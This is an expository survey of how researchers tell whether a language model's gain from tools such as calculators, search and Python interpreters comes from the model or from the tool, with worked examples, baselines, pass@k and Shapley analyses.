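# Capability elicited by tools and capability supplied by tools in language models

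## Two explanations of a gain from tools

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers often connect a model to tools, such as a calculator or a search engine, and the model then succeeds at tasks it failed before. Such a gain has two possible explanations. The tool may have let the model use an ability it already had, or the tool may have done work that the model cannot do.

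Suppose someone asks a model to multiply 48,273 by 9,164 and reply with only the answer. The model writes a number of about the right size with several wrong digits in the middle. With a calculator attached, it passes on the two numbers and copies back 442,373,772. The calculator does the arithmetic, so a far weaker model that could do little more than put two numbers in the right slots would get the same answer.

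Now suppose the same model has to plan a dinner for twelve guests with one oven and a fixed serving time. Halfway through, it forgets that the oven is full until seven and schedules another dish for half past six. When it is given a file for notes, it writes down each decision, rereads the list before making the next one, and produces a plan that works. Everything in the file came from the model, and an instruction to restate all earlier decisions at every step might have worked just as well. A benchmark would score this gain the same as the first, because in both cases a wrong answer became right.

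### What happens when a model calls a tool

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given all the tokens so far. *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026) writes this as $P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, where $x_t$ is the token at position *t* and $x_{<t}$ is all the tokens before it. The program running the model picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and repeats. The model's context is the text it can read at a given moment. Its weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same while it writes.

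A tool call fits into this loop without changing it. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models, the model generates a request containing the tool's name and its arguments (the inputs the tool needs). Another program runs the tool and appends the results to the context, and the model continues generating. "The model never runs anything on its own," according to *How tool use works*, part of Anthropic's Claude documentation. In an example from Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, the model calls a function named get_weather for San Francisco, then replies that it is 15 degrees Celsius and partly cloudy. *What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a variant in which the result replaces the call: "It is check_weather()" becomes "It is sunny", and the model continues with "today".

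Whether a tool returns a temperature the model had no means of knowing or a note the model wrote a minute ago, the result enters the context in the same form. Every later token depends on it just as it depends on the user's question or the model's own earlier sentences. A correct final answer is therefore poor evidence of whether the capability came from the model or the tool.

### Tools and harnesses

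A *tool* is software outside the model that the model can call and whose output it reads. Wang and colleagues define the word in nearly the same way and sort tools into those that perceive, such as a clock that returns the current time, those that act, such as a function that posts a message to a website, and those that compute. Many tools do more than one of these jobs. A search engine, for example, computes which documents match a query and fetches them from the web.

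A *harness*, or scaffold, is the program around a model that prompts it, offers it tools, manages its context and determines when it stops. It differs from a tool in that the harness calls the model, whereas the model calls the tool. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) adds other functions, such as determining where to store information, when to check the work and how to recover from a failure. Memory is a tool if the model chooses when to write and reread a notes file, but part of the harness if the surrounding program saves a summary after every step and pastes it into the next prompt.

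Writers use the word "harness" in different ways. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding systems, counts everything except the model as harness, including tools. Other writers use "scaffold" for what developers assemble before a run, such as instructions and tool descriptions, and "harness" only for the program that then executes it. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) drops that distinction because the running program keeps rebuilding what the developers assembled. In machine learning, "harness" used to mean a suite of tests, as *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) points out. By May 2026, there was enough confusion that the AI platform Hugging Face published a glossary, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*.

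It is useful to separate tools from the harness when explaining a gain, because they can raise a score in different ways. A calculator raises it by computing. A harness may raise it by giving the model a second try or by setting the order of the steps, in which case the engineer who wrote that order has done part of the planning.

The *bare model* is the model working without tools, using only its weights and the text it generates, which may include long reasoning before the answer. The *equipped system* is the model together with its tools and harness. Published results for an "agent", a model set up to take actions over many steps, describe an equipped system. Anthropic says in its guidance on testing that an evaluation of an agent measures the harness and the model working together.

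### Elicited, supplied and joint capability

A success is *elicited* if the model could also achieve it without the tool, through a change that adds no outside information or computation, such as a better prompt or more attempts. The dinner plan is an elicited success if instructing the model to restate earlier decisions works as well as the notes file did. A success is *supplied* if it depends on information or computation from the tool and a much weaker model using the same tool would still mostly achieve it.

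Many successes fit neither description. They show a *joint* capability, which requires both a competent model and the tool. For example, a model that can run programs might be asked how many prime numbers below ten million have digits that add up to 20. A competent model can answer by writing and running a dozen lines of code, though it could not get through the count by hand. A much weaker model could not write the program.

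Wang and colleagues draw nearly the same distinction when they write that tools either "facilitate" what a model does or "extend" it with abilities it lacks. They give a calculator as an example of facilitating and a clock as an example of extending. But they are classifying tools, and the same tool can do either. A calculator adds nothing when a model multiplies 7 by 8, but it may supply the whole answer when the numbers have forty digits. The label for the multiplication at the start could also change. If the model can reach 442,373,772 unaided by writing out the partial products, its success didn't depend on the calculator, which only saved some writing. The label therefore applies to a particular model's success on a particular problem. A benchmark averages over hundreds of problems, so a gain of ten points may include both kinds of success.

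### Competence and performance

Linguists have worked with a related distinction since 1965, when Chomsky separated competence from performance in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*. Competence is a speaker's knowledge of the language, and performance is the use of that language in concrete situations, where limited memory, distraction and slips interfere. Most people have trouble following "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out", though it is grammatical and means that the students recognized a boy, and the boy pointed out a man. Chomsky attributes the difficulty to memory. A listener with limited memory can follow any number of clauses when each one is added to the end of the last, as in "the cat that caught the rat that stole the cheese", but clauses nested inside one another require the listener to remember several unfinished ones at once.

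Chomsky calls an utterance acceptable when people understand it immediately "without paper-and-pencil analysis". Pencil and paper would let most readers untangle a sentence with nested clauses. That gain would be elicited, because it relies on English grammar the readers already know.

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, urges researchers to apply the distinction between performance and competence to machines. The method, borrowed from psychology, is to remove an obstacle unrelated to the ability in question and test again. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they also have poor control of their hands. When psychologists showed them objects floating without support, they stared longer, as if surprised, which showed that they had the knowledge. Chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers raised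 one, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax, which makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence. In Firestone's example from machine vision, nine image-recognition networks learned to judge whether one shape enclosed another but stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, and no superficial constraint seemed to explain the failure.

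Sign language was a fair test of the chimpanzee Nim because it gave him a way to communicate without supplying the grammar. Tools usually supply some of the ability being tested. For example, an English speaker who understands no Mandarin can pass a Mandarin comprehension test with a translation app, but passing wouldn't show that the speaker knows Mandarin.

Chomsky's terms, competence and performance, also do not match elicited and supplied exactly. A person who knows long multiplication but gets a forty-digit product wrong has the competence and fails in performance. If a calculator then gives the right product, the success is supplied even though the person had the competence, because the calculator does all of the computing and a child who never learned the method could press the same keys. Whether the calculator "unlocked" an ability depends on whether ability means knowing a procedure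 or being able to complete it, and people who disagree about what a model can do sometimes disagree only about this definition. The distinction between elicited and supplied at least has the advantage that an experimenter can check it by changing the prompt or swapping the model. Chomsky thought it unlikely that anyone would find a necessary and sufficient test of that sort for grammaticalness, the central notion in the study of competence.

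### Effects with and of a technology

Research on education offers another distinction. *Partners in Cognition* (Salomon, Perkins and Globerson, 1991) separates effects *with* a technology, which occur while a person works with it, from effects *of* a technology, which remain afterwards. *Novel Constructivist Learning Environments and Novel Technologies* uses the example of a metronome. A pianist keeps better time while it ticks, but this doesn't show that the pianist's own sense of rhythm has improved.

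Perkins (1993) describes effects with a technology as "amplifications of the user's cognitive powers". This description does not distinguish elicited effects, where the user does the work, from supplied effects, where the tool does it. The contrasting category, effects of a technology, covers lasting changes in the user. A person may learn something merely by using a tool, but a model's weights do not change in use, so a tool can have a lasting effect on the model itself only if developers train the model further, for example on records of its work with the tool.

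Salomon and colleagues also ask whether intelligence is a property of the individual or of the joint system. They allow for both views, so intelligence can be assessed by what the person retains or by how well the partnership performs.

### The extended mind

In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) question where most people draw the boundary between thinker and tool. They argue that a process outside the head is part of thinking if it would count as thinking inside the head. One of their examples is the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape 90 degrees on the screen takes about 100 milliseconds, plus 200 to select the button, while rotating it mentally takes about 1,000. Players press the button partly to find out whether the shape fits, which they would otherwise do by mental rotation.

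Clark and Chalmers's best-known case is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, much as another person would recall it. Clark and Chalmers conclude that he believed the museum was at that address even before he looked. Gertler, a philosopher who has written a reply, calls this the more contentious part of their argument. The other part holds that a calculator someone always carries may be part of that person's cognitive processing.

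Clark and Chalmers argue that whether an external resource counts as part of someone's cognition depends on reliable access. This is their answer to the objection that real cognition is portable, since a brain goes wherever its owner goes but a notebook or calculator can be left behind. Otto always has his notebook with him, consults it easily, trusts what it contains, and put the contents there himself. Clark and Chalmers expect the internet to fail several of these conditions for most people. By the same standards, there is a fair case for counting a notes file that a model wrote and always rereads as part of the thinker, and a weak case for counting a web search.

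In *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), Zhou, Chai and colleagues set aside the metaphysics and treat where to put the boundary between agent and environment as a design choice that affects a language model's performance. They also revive the psychologist Donald Norman's observation that a shopping list does not enlarge anyone's memory but replaces the task of recalling with the easier task of recognizing. Similarly, the notes file in the dinner plan example elicited the model's skill at planning but did not reveal a hidden ability to remember, because with the file the model no longer had to remember.

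Accepting the extended mind would not settle whether a tool elicits or supplies the capability behind a gain. Clark and Chalmers observe that a combined system gets worse when it loses its external part, just as it would if it lost part of its brain. A lower score without the tool therefore shows that the tool contributed, but not how. Keeping the tool and changing its user is more informative. A stranger who picked up Otto's notebook would find the museum too, and experiments that give a strong model's tools to a weak one use the same idea.

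### Why the difference matters

Elicited and supplied gains should change differently as models improve, which matters for forecasting what models with tools will do. An elicited gain depends on competence the model already has. It should appear once training has produced that competence and fade when later models use it without the tool, for example by restating their plans unprompted. A supplied gain is available even to a weak model, so it should change little from one model to the next until models learn to do the tool's job without it. Joint gains could keep rising as either the model or the tool improves.

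The source of a gain also affects where the risk lies. Suppose a model with tools can break into a protected computer network. If the tools only elicited that capability, it lies in the model's weights, so anyone who copies the weights gets it too, and a user without the tools may get the same result with a better prompt. If a specialized program supplied the capability, access to the program matters more, and safeguards on one model achieve little if a weaker model could operate the same program.

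## Experiments that separate the model's share from the tool's

To find out where a gain comes from, researchers change one part of the equipped system and rerun the test. They can do this in several ways, and each leaves some questions unanswered. We can compare them using a hypothetical model that solves 80 out of 100 tasks with a tool.

### Removing the tool or running it alone

The simplest experiment is to remove the tool and test the same model on the same tasks, which gives the *no-tool baseline*. If this baseline is 40 in the invented example, the tool added 40 points, but subtracting the scores doesn't show how.

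The baseline's score also depends on how much effort went into it. In the early 2020s, many researchers reported gains from few-shot tool use, in which a handful of worked examples in the prompt show the model how to call a tool. Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Tool-Assisted Generation Strategies*, tested five such methods in 342 experiments with four models and four sets of questions. In 10 of the 16 pairings of a model with a question set, the best method used no tool. Earlier comparisons had often kept the prompt written for the tool but switched the tool off, so that the model had to fill in the result itself. This can handicap the model, because the best way to solve a problem without a calculator may not involve writing calculator calls. Jacovi and colleagues also used ordinary step-by-step reasoning as a baseline. Each kind of baseline beat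 the other about equally often, so a study that ran only one could easily overstate what the tool added.

The finding is now dated. It concerned models such as GPT-3, and most of the errors in a sample came from passing the wrong input to the tool. By the following year, Jacovi (2024), in *Few-shot tool-use doesn’t really work (yet)*, thought training models to use tools was more promising. The advice about baselines still applies, and it extends to compute. The tool methods processed 5 to 10 times as much prompt text as the baselines and generated 2 to 5 times as much text. A fair baseline would let the model without tools use the same amount of compute for longer reasoning or extra attempts.

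The reverse experiment keeps the tool and removes the model, which gives the *tool-only baseline*. Something still has to operate the tool, so researchers use a simple driver, which can be a simple rule, random choices or a very weak model. Some olympiad geometry programs solve many problems without a language model. Suppose a simple driver solves 25 of the 100 tasks in the invented example. A high tool-only score is good evidence that the tool supplies the capability, but a low score may only mean that the driver was poor, since a better rule would raise the score without any change to the tool.

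### Dummy tools and simulated tools

Removing a tool also removes its instructions and call format, which may also affect the score. A *dummy tool* keeps both, and the model calls it as usual, but it returns a placeholder instead of useful output.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, ran this test on grade-school arithmetic problems, most of them with distracting material added. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, solved 90.7% by reasoning in prose, 76.6% with a calculator and 48.8% with a dummy calculator. The model therefore scored 28 points higher with the real calculator than with the dummy, but 14 points lower than when it reasoned in prose.

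Most of the loss in accuracy came from making the calls. When the model had to write in the format for tool calls but had no tool to call, it still solved 86.8% of the problems. With a calculator rigged to always return the correct final answer, it solved only 82.2%, because it sometimes failed to pass that answer on. A dummy tool is therefore not a neutral baseline, since a model that relies on a tool and gets a useless result may do worse than one that never called it. The 28 points measure how much real output helps a model that is already relying on the tool, and they overstate how many more problems the calculator lets the model solve. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea further by deleting either the call or its result from the record of a run and keeping the other.

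Another option is to make the model simulate the tool by writing the request as before and then working out the result itself. This keeps the plan the same and changes only the *executor*, which is whatever carries out the steps. Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, use this method to compare a model working through its own program in text with Python running the same program. If the simulation succeeds, the model did not need the tool for that problem. If it fails, the model may still know the procedure but have made a mistake in a long calculation. The method also works only for tools that compute, such as calculators, because a model simulating a weather service would have to invent the data.

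### Swapping in a weaker model

One experiment swaps in a weaker model and keeps the tool, the harness and the tasks the same. If the weaker model scores almost as well, the tool supplied most of the capability. A large drop in score is harder to interpret, because elicited and joint successes both require a competent model and the swap cannot distinguish them. The weaker model may also fail for a trivial reason, such as writing its calls in the wrong format, even when the tool does all the difficult work.

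A harness that suits one model can hold back another. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a trial of three models in four harnesses on 15 simulated retail customer-service tasks. GPT-4o tied with Claude Haiku 4.5 in one harness, beat it by one task in another and came last in a third. With so few tasks, some of this may be chance, but a researcher who had tried only one harness would have reported a ranking that didn't hold in the others. It is safer to test every model both with and without the tool and compare the gains.

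### Comparing solved sets

Two systems with the same score may solve different problems. Comparing their *solved sets*, the lists of problems each answers correctly, shows differences that are lost in an average score. In the invented example, the equipped system solved 80 tasks, 38 of which the model had also solved without the tool. The other 42 were new, and the equipped system failed 2 tasks that the bare model had solved, so the net gain was 40 points.

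In the tool-only condition, the simple driver solved 25 tasks. Even if all 25 are among the 42 new ones, there are at least 17 new tasks that neither the bare model nor the driver solved. These are only candidates for joint capability, because a better prompt might have let the bare model solve some of them.

Overlap between solved sets can mislead when the test is easy. Zhang and colleagues found that plain reasoning solved 95% of the 780 arithmetic problems that GPT-4.1-mini solved with the real calculator but not with the dummy. This is weak evidence that the calculator added almost nothing, because plain reasoning solved 91% of all the problems, so the overlap was likely to be high whatever the calculator did. When a score is already near the maximum, a tool can add little to it (a ceiling effect), and the test doesn't measure how much the same tool would help with harder problems. Jacovi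 and colleagues warn of a related problem, that a model may have seen public test questions in training and so have less need of a tool.

Chance also moves problems in and out of a solved set. *AgentLens* (2026) describes five runs of one unchanged coding agent on 32 test cases. The agent passed 15 every time, failed 1 every time, and got different results from run to run on the other 16. Comparing two of those runs would show tasks "gained" and "lost" even though no tool had changed. Average scores are steadier but still vary. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that a coding agent's score differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation that detecting a gain of 2 points takes about 9 runs and detecting a gain of 1 point takes about 36.

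One safeguard is to repeat each condition and count a task as solved only if the system usually succeeds. Another is McNemar's test, which Tong and colleagues use. It uses only the tasks on which two conditions differ and checks whether they split more unevenly than coin tosses would. In the invented example, 44 tasks changed, 42 of them in the tool's favor. Luck could easily produce a split of 7 to 3, but 42 to 2 is far too uneven to be luck.

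### Giving the bare model more attempts

A model can solve some problems only occasionally. *Pass@k* is the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If the model without the tool catches up with the model with it when both get many attempts, the tool mainly made success more reliable, and the gain was largely elicited.

To estimate pass@k for one problem, researchers make *n* attempts, count the number *c* that are correct, and calculate the chance that a random group of *k* attempts contains at least one correct answer:

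$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that all *k* attempts are wrong. With 10 attempts of which 1 is correct, pass@5 is 0.5, because half of all possible groups of five include the correct one. The more obvious method uses the observed success rate of 0.1 to compute $1-(1-0.1)^5$, which is about 0.41. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that this method consistently underestimates the true value.

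Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, compared a model that could run Python with one that reasoned only in text, allowing each up to 256 attempts at competition mathematics problems. The model with Python solved more problems at every number of attempts. Of 512 hard problems, it solved 15.4% that the text-only model failed in all 256 attempts, while the text-only model solved only 1.8% that the model with Python failed.

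Lin and Xu also give an idealized case in which more attempts barely help. A solution must include a random-looking string of *m* bits, the output of a function that only the tool can compute. Without the tool, the model can only guess the string, and each guess has a $2^{-m}$ chance of being right. For 20 bits this is about one in a million, and each further bit halves it.

Guessing causes the opposite problem when there are few possible answers. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) gave a model a test of probability questions that had only 30 different answers between them, and after 8,192 attempts it had solved every question. A program that picked at random from 30 answers would have an 89% chance of finding the right one within 64 attempts. Dragoi and colleagues propose counting only the problems that a model solves in at least a set fraction of its attempts, such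 as 20%. This excludes most lucky guesses, though it may also exclude rare successes from real reasoning. Pass@k also has a practical limitation, because it counts a problem as solved if one of many answers is correct, even if nobody could tell which one.

When a model uses tools, the number of calls per attempt matters as well as the number of attempts. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) vary both in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* Their example is a question about the nationality of a film's director. The first search finds the director's name, which the model needs for the second. If each attempt allows only one search, more attempts will not help unless the model happens to know or guess the rest. A score that rises with more searches per attempt but not with more attempts therefore suggests that the information from the searches mattered.

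### Removing a tool after training

Taking a tool away is less informative if the model learned to depend on it. Bai, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, trained a model on mathematics problems by rewarding correct answers while it had access to a Python interpreter. Late in training, it wrote code for nearly every problem. When they stopped running its code, its performance fell sharply, which they attribute to its reliance on running code. Part of such a drop may come from disrupting the model's learned habits, so the drop can overstate how much the interpreter contributed. The same model might have learned to solve some of those problems in prose if its training had rewarded that.

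A fairer comparison uses a second model trained without the tool from the same starting point. Guo and colleagues train one on problems from the same source as their agent's, with the tool calls removed from the worked solutions. But then the two models differ in their training as well as in their access to the tool. This problem is worse in Lin and Xu's pass@k result, where the model with Python had extra training in mathematics and the text-only model in that comparison did not, so some of the gap may come from the training. The cleanest design would train both models equally, then test each with and without the tool.

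### Dividing the credit

Researchers sometimes want a single figure for each part's contribution. A common choice is the Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games. It adds the parts one at a time, records how much each raises the score, and averages over every possible order. For a model and a tool there are only two orders. If *v* is the score of a combination and a system with neither part scores zero, the model's share is

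$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,v(\text{model})+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big[v(\text{both})-v(\text{tool})\big]$$

and the tool's share is the same with the two swapped. The table works this out for the invented example, then repeats it with a driver so poor that the tool alone solves nothing.

| Tool-only score | Order | Model adds | Tool adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Model first | 40 | 40 |
| 25 | Tool first | 55 | 25 |
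| 25 | **Average (Shapley share)** | **47.5** | **32.5** |
| 0 | Model first | 40 | 40 |
| 0 | Tool first | 80 | 0 |
| 0 | **Average (Shapley share)** | **60** | **20** |

The tool's share drops from 32.5 to 20 only because the driver in the tool-only test got worse. The model, the tool and their combined score are unchanged. Together, the model and tool solve 15 more tasks than the sum of their separate scores in the first version, and 40 more in the second. This surplus is the interaction between them, and the Shapley value assigns half of it to each. The equal split comes from the method's rule that parts which contribute equally must get equal shares, not from anything the experiment measured.

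The score of 80 can't be divided into a share due to the model and a share due to the tool, just as a rectangle's area can't be divided between its width and its height. A rectangle 8 meters wide and 5 meters high covers 40 square meters, and it would cover none if either dimension were zero. We can still measure the effect of changing one dimension. Another meter of width would add 5 square meters at this height and 10 if the height were doubled. Similarly, "this tool adds 40 points for this model on these tasks" is a well-defined result, but the same tool may add a different amount for another model.

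Real systems show the same dependence. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five agent components on questions that require several facts. With a small Llama model, access to tools had a Shapley share of 0.177 on a scale from 0 to 1, and an instruction to plan had a share of −0.029, so on average planning made the answers worse. When an agent with tools also evaluated its own work, its score fell by 0.072 with the small model but rose by the same amount with a larger one, in single runs of 100 questions. Every calculation kept the model fixed, so the shares divide up only what the components added and do not measure the model's own contribution.

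The shares also depend on what the researchers score. *AgentSHAP* (2025) rates each set of tools by how closely the agent's answer resembles the one it gives with all its tools. A tool that leads the agent to a wrong answer can receive a large share, because the method measures a tool's influence on the answer, not whether the answer is correct.

Researchers can also report the interaction between model and harness separately instead of dividing it between them. *MedicalHarness* (2026) splits the variation in scores into parts for the model, the harness, their interaction and repeated runs. It also gives a combined "harness share" that includes the whole interaction. Counting the interaction as the model's would be equally defensible, so the separate figures are more useful.

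## Python interpreters: writing a program and running it

An interpreter is software that runs programs. A language model with access to one, usually for the programming language Python, can answer a question by writing a program and reading the result. Suppose a theater sells 340 tickets at 12 dollars each, refunds 15 of them and pays 1,250 dollars for the hall. To find out how much money is left, a model could write:

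```python
tickets = 340 - 15
income = tickets * 12
left = income - 1250
print(left)
```

The interpreter runs the four lines and returns 2650. The model still had to work out that a refund reduces the number of tickets and that the hall is a cost, but it didn't have to multiply 325 by 12. This separation makes interpreters convenient to study, because an experimenter can choose what runs the model's program.

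### Program-aided reasoning

*PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) tested this method with Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Codex solved 19.7% when it answered immediately, 65.6% when it first reasoned in prose, and 72.0% when it wrote programs for Python to run. Another group published a very similar method, program-of-thoughts prompting, shortly afterward. These scores are now out of date, since small models from 2025 solve about nine in ten such problems in prose, but the follow-up experiments are still useful because they show which part of the method helped.

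In one test, Gao and colleagues replaced a number in each problem with a random integer of up to seven digits. The model's accuracy fell to 23.1% when it reasoned in prose, but it still solved 61.2% of the problems when it wrote programs. In 16 of the 25 cases they examined, the prose reasoning was nearly the same as for the original problem, so the model had kept its plan and got the arithmetic wrong. Using large numbers in the prompt's worked examples barely helped. The comparison may favor programs slightly, because Gao and colleagues computed most of the correct answers by rerunning Codex's programs with the new numbers. They checked 25 of those programs and found no mistakes.

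On problems with the original small numbers, the bare model could also catch up through repeated attempts. When Codex made 40 attempts at each problem and gave its most common answer, prose reasoning reached 78.0%, more than a single program per problem had achieved, and programs reached 80.4%. Much of the gain on ordinary word problems was therefore elicited. The gain on large numbers appears to have been supplied, since neither the model's usual reasoning nor a better-matched prompt came close to it.

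The way the model wrote its programs also mattered. When the examples in the prompt used single letters as variable names, Codex's score fell from 71.8% to 59.0%, and comments explaining each letter brought it back to 69.0%. Examples that squeezed the whole calculation into one line lowered the score to 47.8%. Python would run the theater program just as well if "tickets" were called "a" or if the calculation were on one line, so the model must have been writing worse programs. Spelling out the steps seems to help a model plan in code much as it does in prose.

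A model that is bad at programming gains nothing from an interpreter. OpenAI's text-davinci-001 solved 26.5% of the problems in prose and only 8.6% with programs, while text-davinci-002 solved 46.9% in prose and 65.8% with programs. With text-davinci-003, the scores were 65.3% and 69.8%, and the gap narrowed mostly because the model got better at prose. All three had the same interpreter, so text-davinci-002's 19-point gain from programs came from a joint capability that required both a model that could program and a tool that could calculate.

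Gao and colleagues also asked Codex to state the result of its own program without running it. It solved 23.2% of the problems, which they took as evidence that the benefit comes mainly from the interpreter. However, Codex had to write the answer directly after the program, with no space to work through it line by line, so it is unsurprising that it did little better than when it answered immediately.

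### The same program with two executors

Tong and colleagues gave models that space in the experiment mentioned earlier, in which a model simulates its own program in text and Python executes the same program. Each model also solved every problem in prose. Prose and executed code differ in both the language of the solution and the executor. Simulated code lets the two effects be measured separately, because it differs from prose only in the language and from executed code only in the executor.

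The experiment covered 1,113 problems from 40 tasks, including arithmetic, sorting, searching text and finding routes through networks. Six models attempted each problem three times. They solved 17.21% in prose, 17.37% when they wrote code and simulated running it, and 48.84% when Python ran the code. The difference between prose and simulated code was not distinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval −0.30 to 0.61 percentage points). Writing the solution as code therefore made a detectable difference only when Python, rather than the model, executed it.

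Because both executors received the same program, the gain from running it is the share of cases in which only Python got the right answer, minus the share in which only the model did:

$$33.08\% - 1.61\% = 31.47\%$$

The programs were correct in 48.84% of cases, and the models simulated about a third of those correctly. For the other correct programs, the model had written a working method but failed to carry it out. The interpreter could do little to fix bad methods, though. About 70% of the failures with executed code came from programs that ran normally but returned a wrong answer.

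The scores for each model, in percent, show how much the interpreter evened them out:

| Model | Prose | Simulated code | Executed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.3 | 23.6 | 47.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.7 | 20.5 | 50.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.5 | 18.1 | 51.8 |
| Codestral | 15.0 | 15.8 | 52.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.1 | 12.9 | 49.1 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 12.7 | 13.2 | 42.1 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked first of the six models in prose but fifth when Python ran the code. The tool seems to supply the capability when swapping one model for another barely changes the result, so whether a gain counts as supplied or joint depends on how weak the tested models are. All six models can write standard algorithms, but text-davinci-001 would probably have failed at most of these tasks even with Python.

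Besides following instructions reliably, Python gave the model access to code that other people had written. Tong and colleagues installed five libraries of such code, including PuLP, which passes optimization problems to a specialized solver. A program that calls PuLP may be only a few lines long, but a model simulating that program has to do the solver's work as well. The gain from executing code instead of simulating it was largest on NP-hard optimization and routing problems, such as finding the shortest tour of a set of cities, where the number of possible solutions grows very rapidly with the size of the problem. Executed code solved 69.7% of these problems, and simulated code solved 16.8%. These problems made up about a third of the total and contributed more than half of the overall gain.

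At the other extreme, no model solved any problem in ten of the 40 tasks by any of the three methods. Those tasks include sorting, which all six models can surely program, so the cause may be the format of the answers. Whatever the cause, an average over these 40 tasks is a poor predictor of how much an interpreter would help with a different mix of tasks.

Most of the models were also small or old. Tong and colleagues tried two stronger ones on a subset of 350 problems. GPT-5.4 solved 42.6% in prose, 41.4% by simulating code and 54.0% by running it in Python, so execution added about 13 points. That gain may be too high, because the Python figure leaves out 26 answers that the grading program couldn't read. Counting those as wrong reduces it to 9 points. For Claude Opus 4.6, the program could read 330 answers in prose but only 158 and 138 in the two code conditions, which is too uneven for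 a fair comparison. The GPT-5.4 result suggests that better models can work through more of their own programs without an interpreter, and developers can train this skill by having a model predict what programs will output. Even so, the gap between simulating and running code should reappear on larger problems. It widened in the main experiment as problems got harder, and other researchers have found that interpreters help in the same way with long puzzles.

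### The invisible leash

These tasks have textbook solutions. Competition mathematics demands more planning, and the question of what an interpreter adds there has become linked to a dispute about training. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model attempts many problems, a program checks its answers, and training reinforces the kinds of output that led to correct ones. This reliably raises the share of problems the model solves on its first attempt. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argues that the training adds no new reasoning, because the base model (the model before this training) could already find the same solutions given many attempts, along with some that the trained model had lost.

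*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gave this limit its popular name. Its original argument used the base model's *support*, which is the set of all texts *y* that the model has a nonzero probability $q(y \mid x)$ of producing in answer to a prompt *x*. Training that only reweights the model's own outputs can't reinforce an output that never occurs, so the trained model's support must lie inside the base model's.

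But a standard language model gives every token a nonzero probability, so its support already includes every finite text. A limit based on support therefore excludes none of these texts. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this in their revised paper and instead use *empirical support*, the problems a model solves at least once in a fixed number of attempts. They also softened the subtitle from why such training "may not" escape its origin to why it "may or may not".

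Their measurements show that training of this kind mostly elicits what the base model could already do. One trained model with 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) solved 48 problems that its base model had missed, and missed 175 that the base model had solved. Both solved another 2,388. On a set of graph-coloring puzzles, training raised the success rate on the first attempt from 12% to 96%, but with 2,048 attempts both models solved every puzzle. On questions about counting legs, the trained model scored 28% on the first attempt and the base model 4%, but after 1,024 attempts the trained model had reached only 30% and the base model 40%.

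It is less clear how firmly the leash holds. Wu and colleagues tested models of up to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and every model came to solve at least a few new problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports a method that raises the share of problems solved within 256 attempts above the base model's. The method finds problems at the edge of the model's ability, provides a teacher's guidance on them, and then applies reinforcement learning. Because the guidance comes from outside the model, this result is compatible with the more modest claim that a model that learns only from its own attempts rarely gets far beyond them.

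### Lin and Xu's theorem

A tool also brings in something from outside, and Lin and Xu set out to prove that this breaks the leash. They start from the support of a model and then set a minimum probability $\varepsilon$, because an output that occurs once in a billion attempts is of no practical use. In their version, the empirical support contains the outputs with at least that probability:

$$\mathrm{supp}_\varepsilon(p)=\{\,y : p(y \mid x)\ge \varepsilon\,\}$$

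The theorem states that for some $\varepsilon$ and some family of problems, the empirical support of a text-only model is a strict subset of that of the same model with a tool. For this to hold, the model with the tool must be able to produce everything the text-only model can, and something more.

For the first, Lin and Xu point out that the equipped system can ignore the tool and write the same text. This shows that the text has nonzero probability, but not that its probability stays above $\varepsilon$. A trained model that nearly always writes code when it has Python may hardly ever produce the prose solution it would have found without it.

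The second part is the idealized case described earlier, in which a solution *y* must contain a string of *m* bits that only the tool can compute. The tool here is a *random oracle*, an imaginary black box that returns a random string for each new input and repeats it whenever it receives the same input again. The probabilities of producing the solution with and without the oracle are related by

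$$q_{\text{text}}(y \mid x)=p_{\text{tool}}(y \mid x)\cdot 2^{-m}$$

If the equipped system succeeds half the time and the string has 20 bits, then at $\varepsilon = 0.001$ the solution is in the equipped system's empirical support but not in the bare model's.

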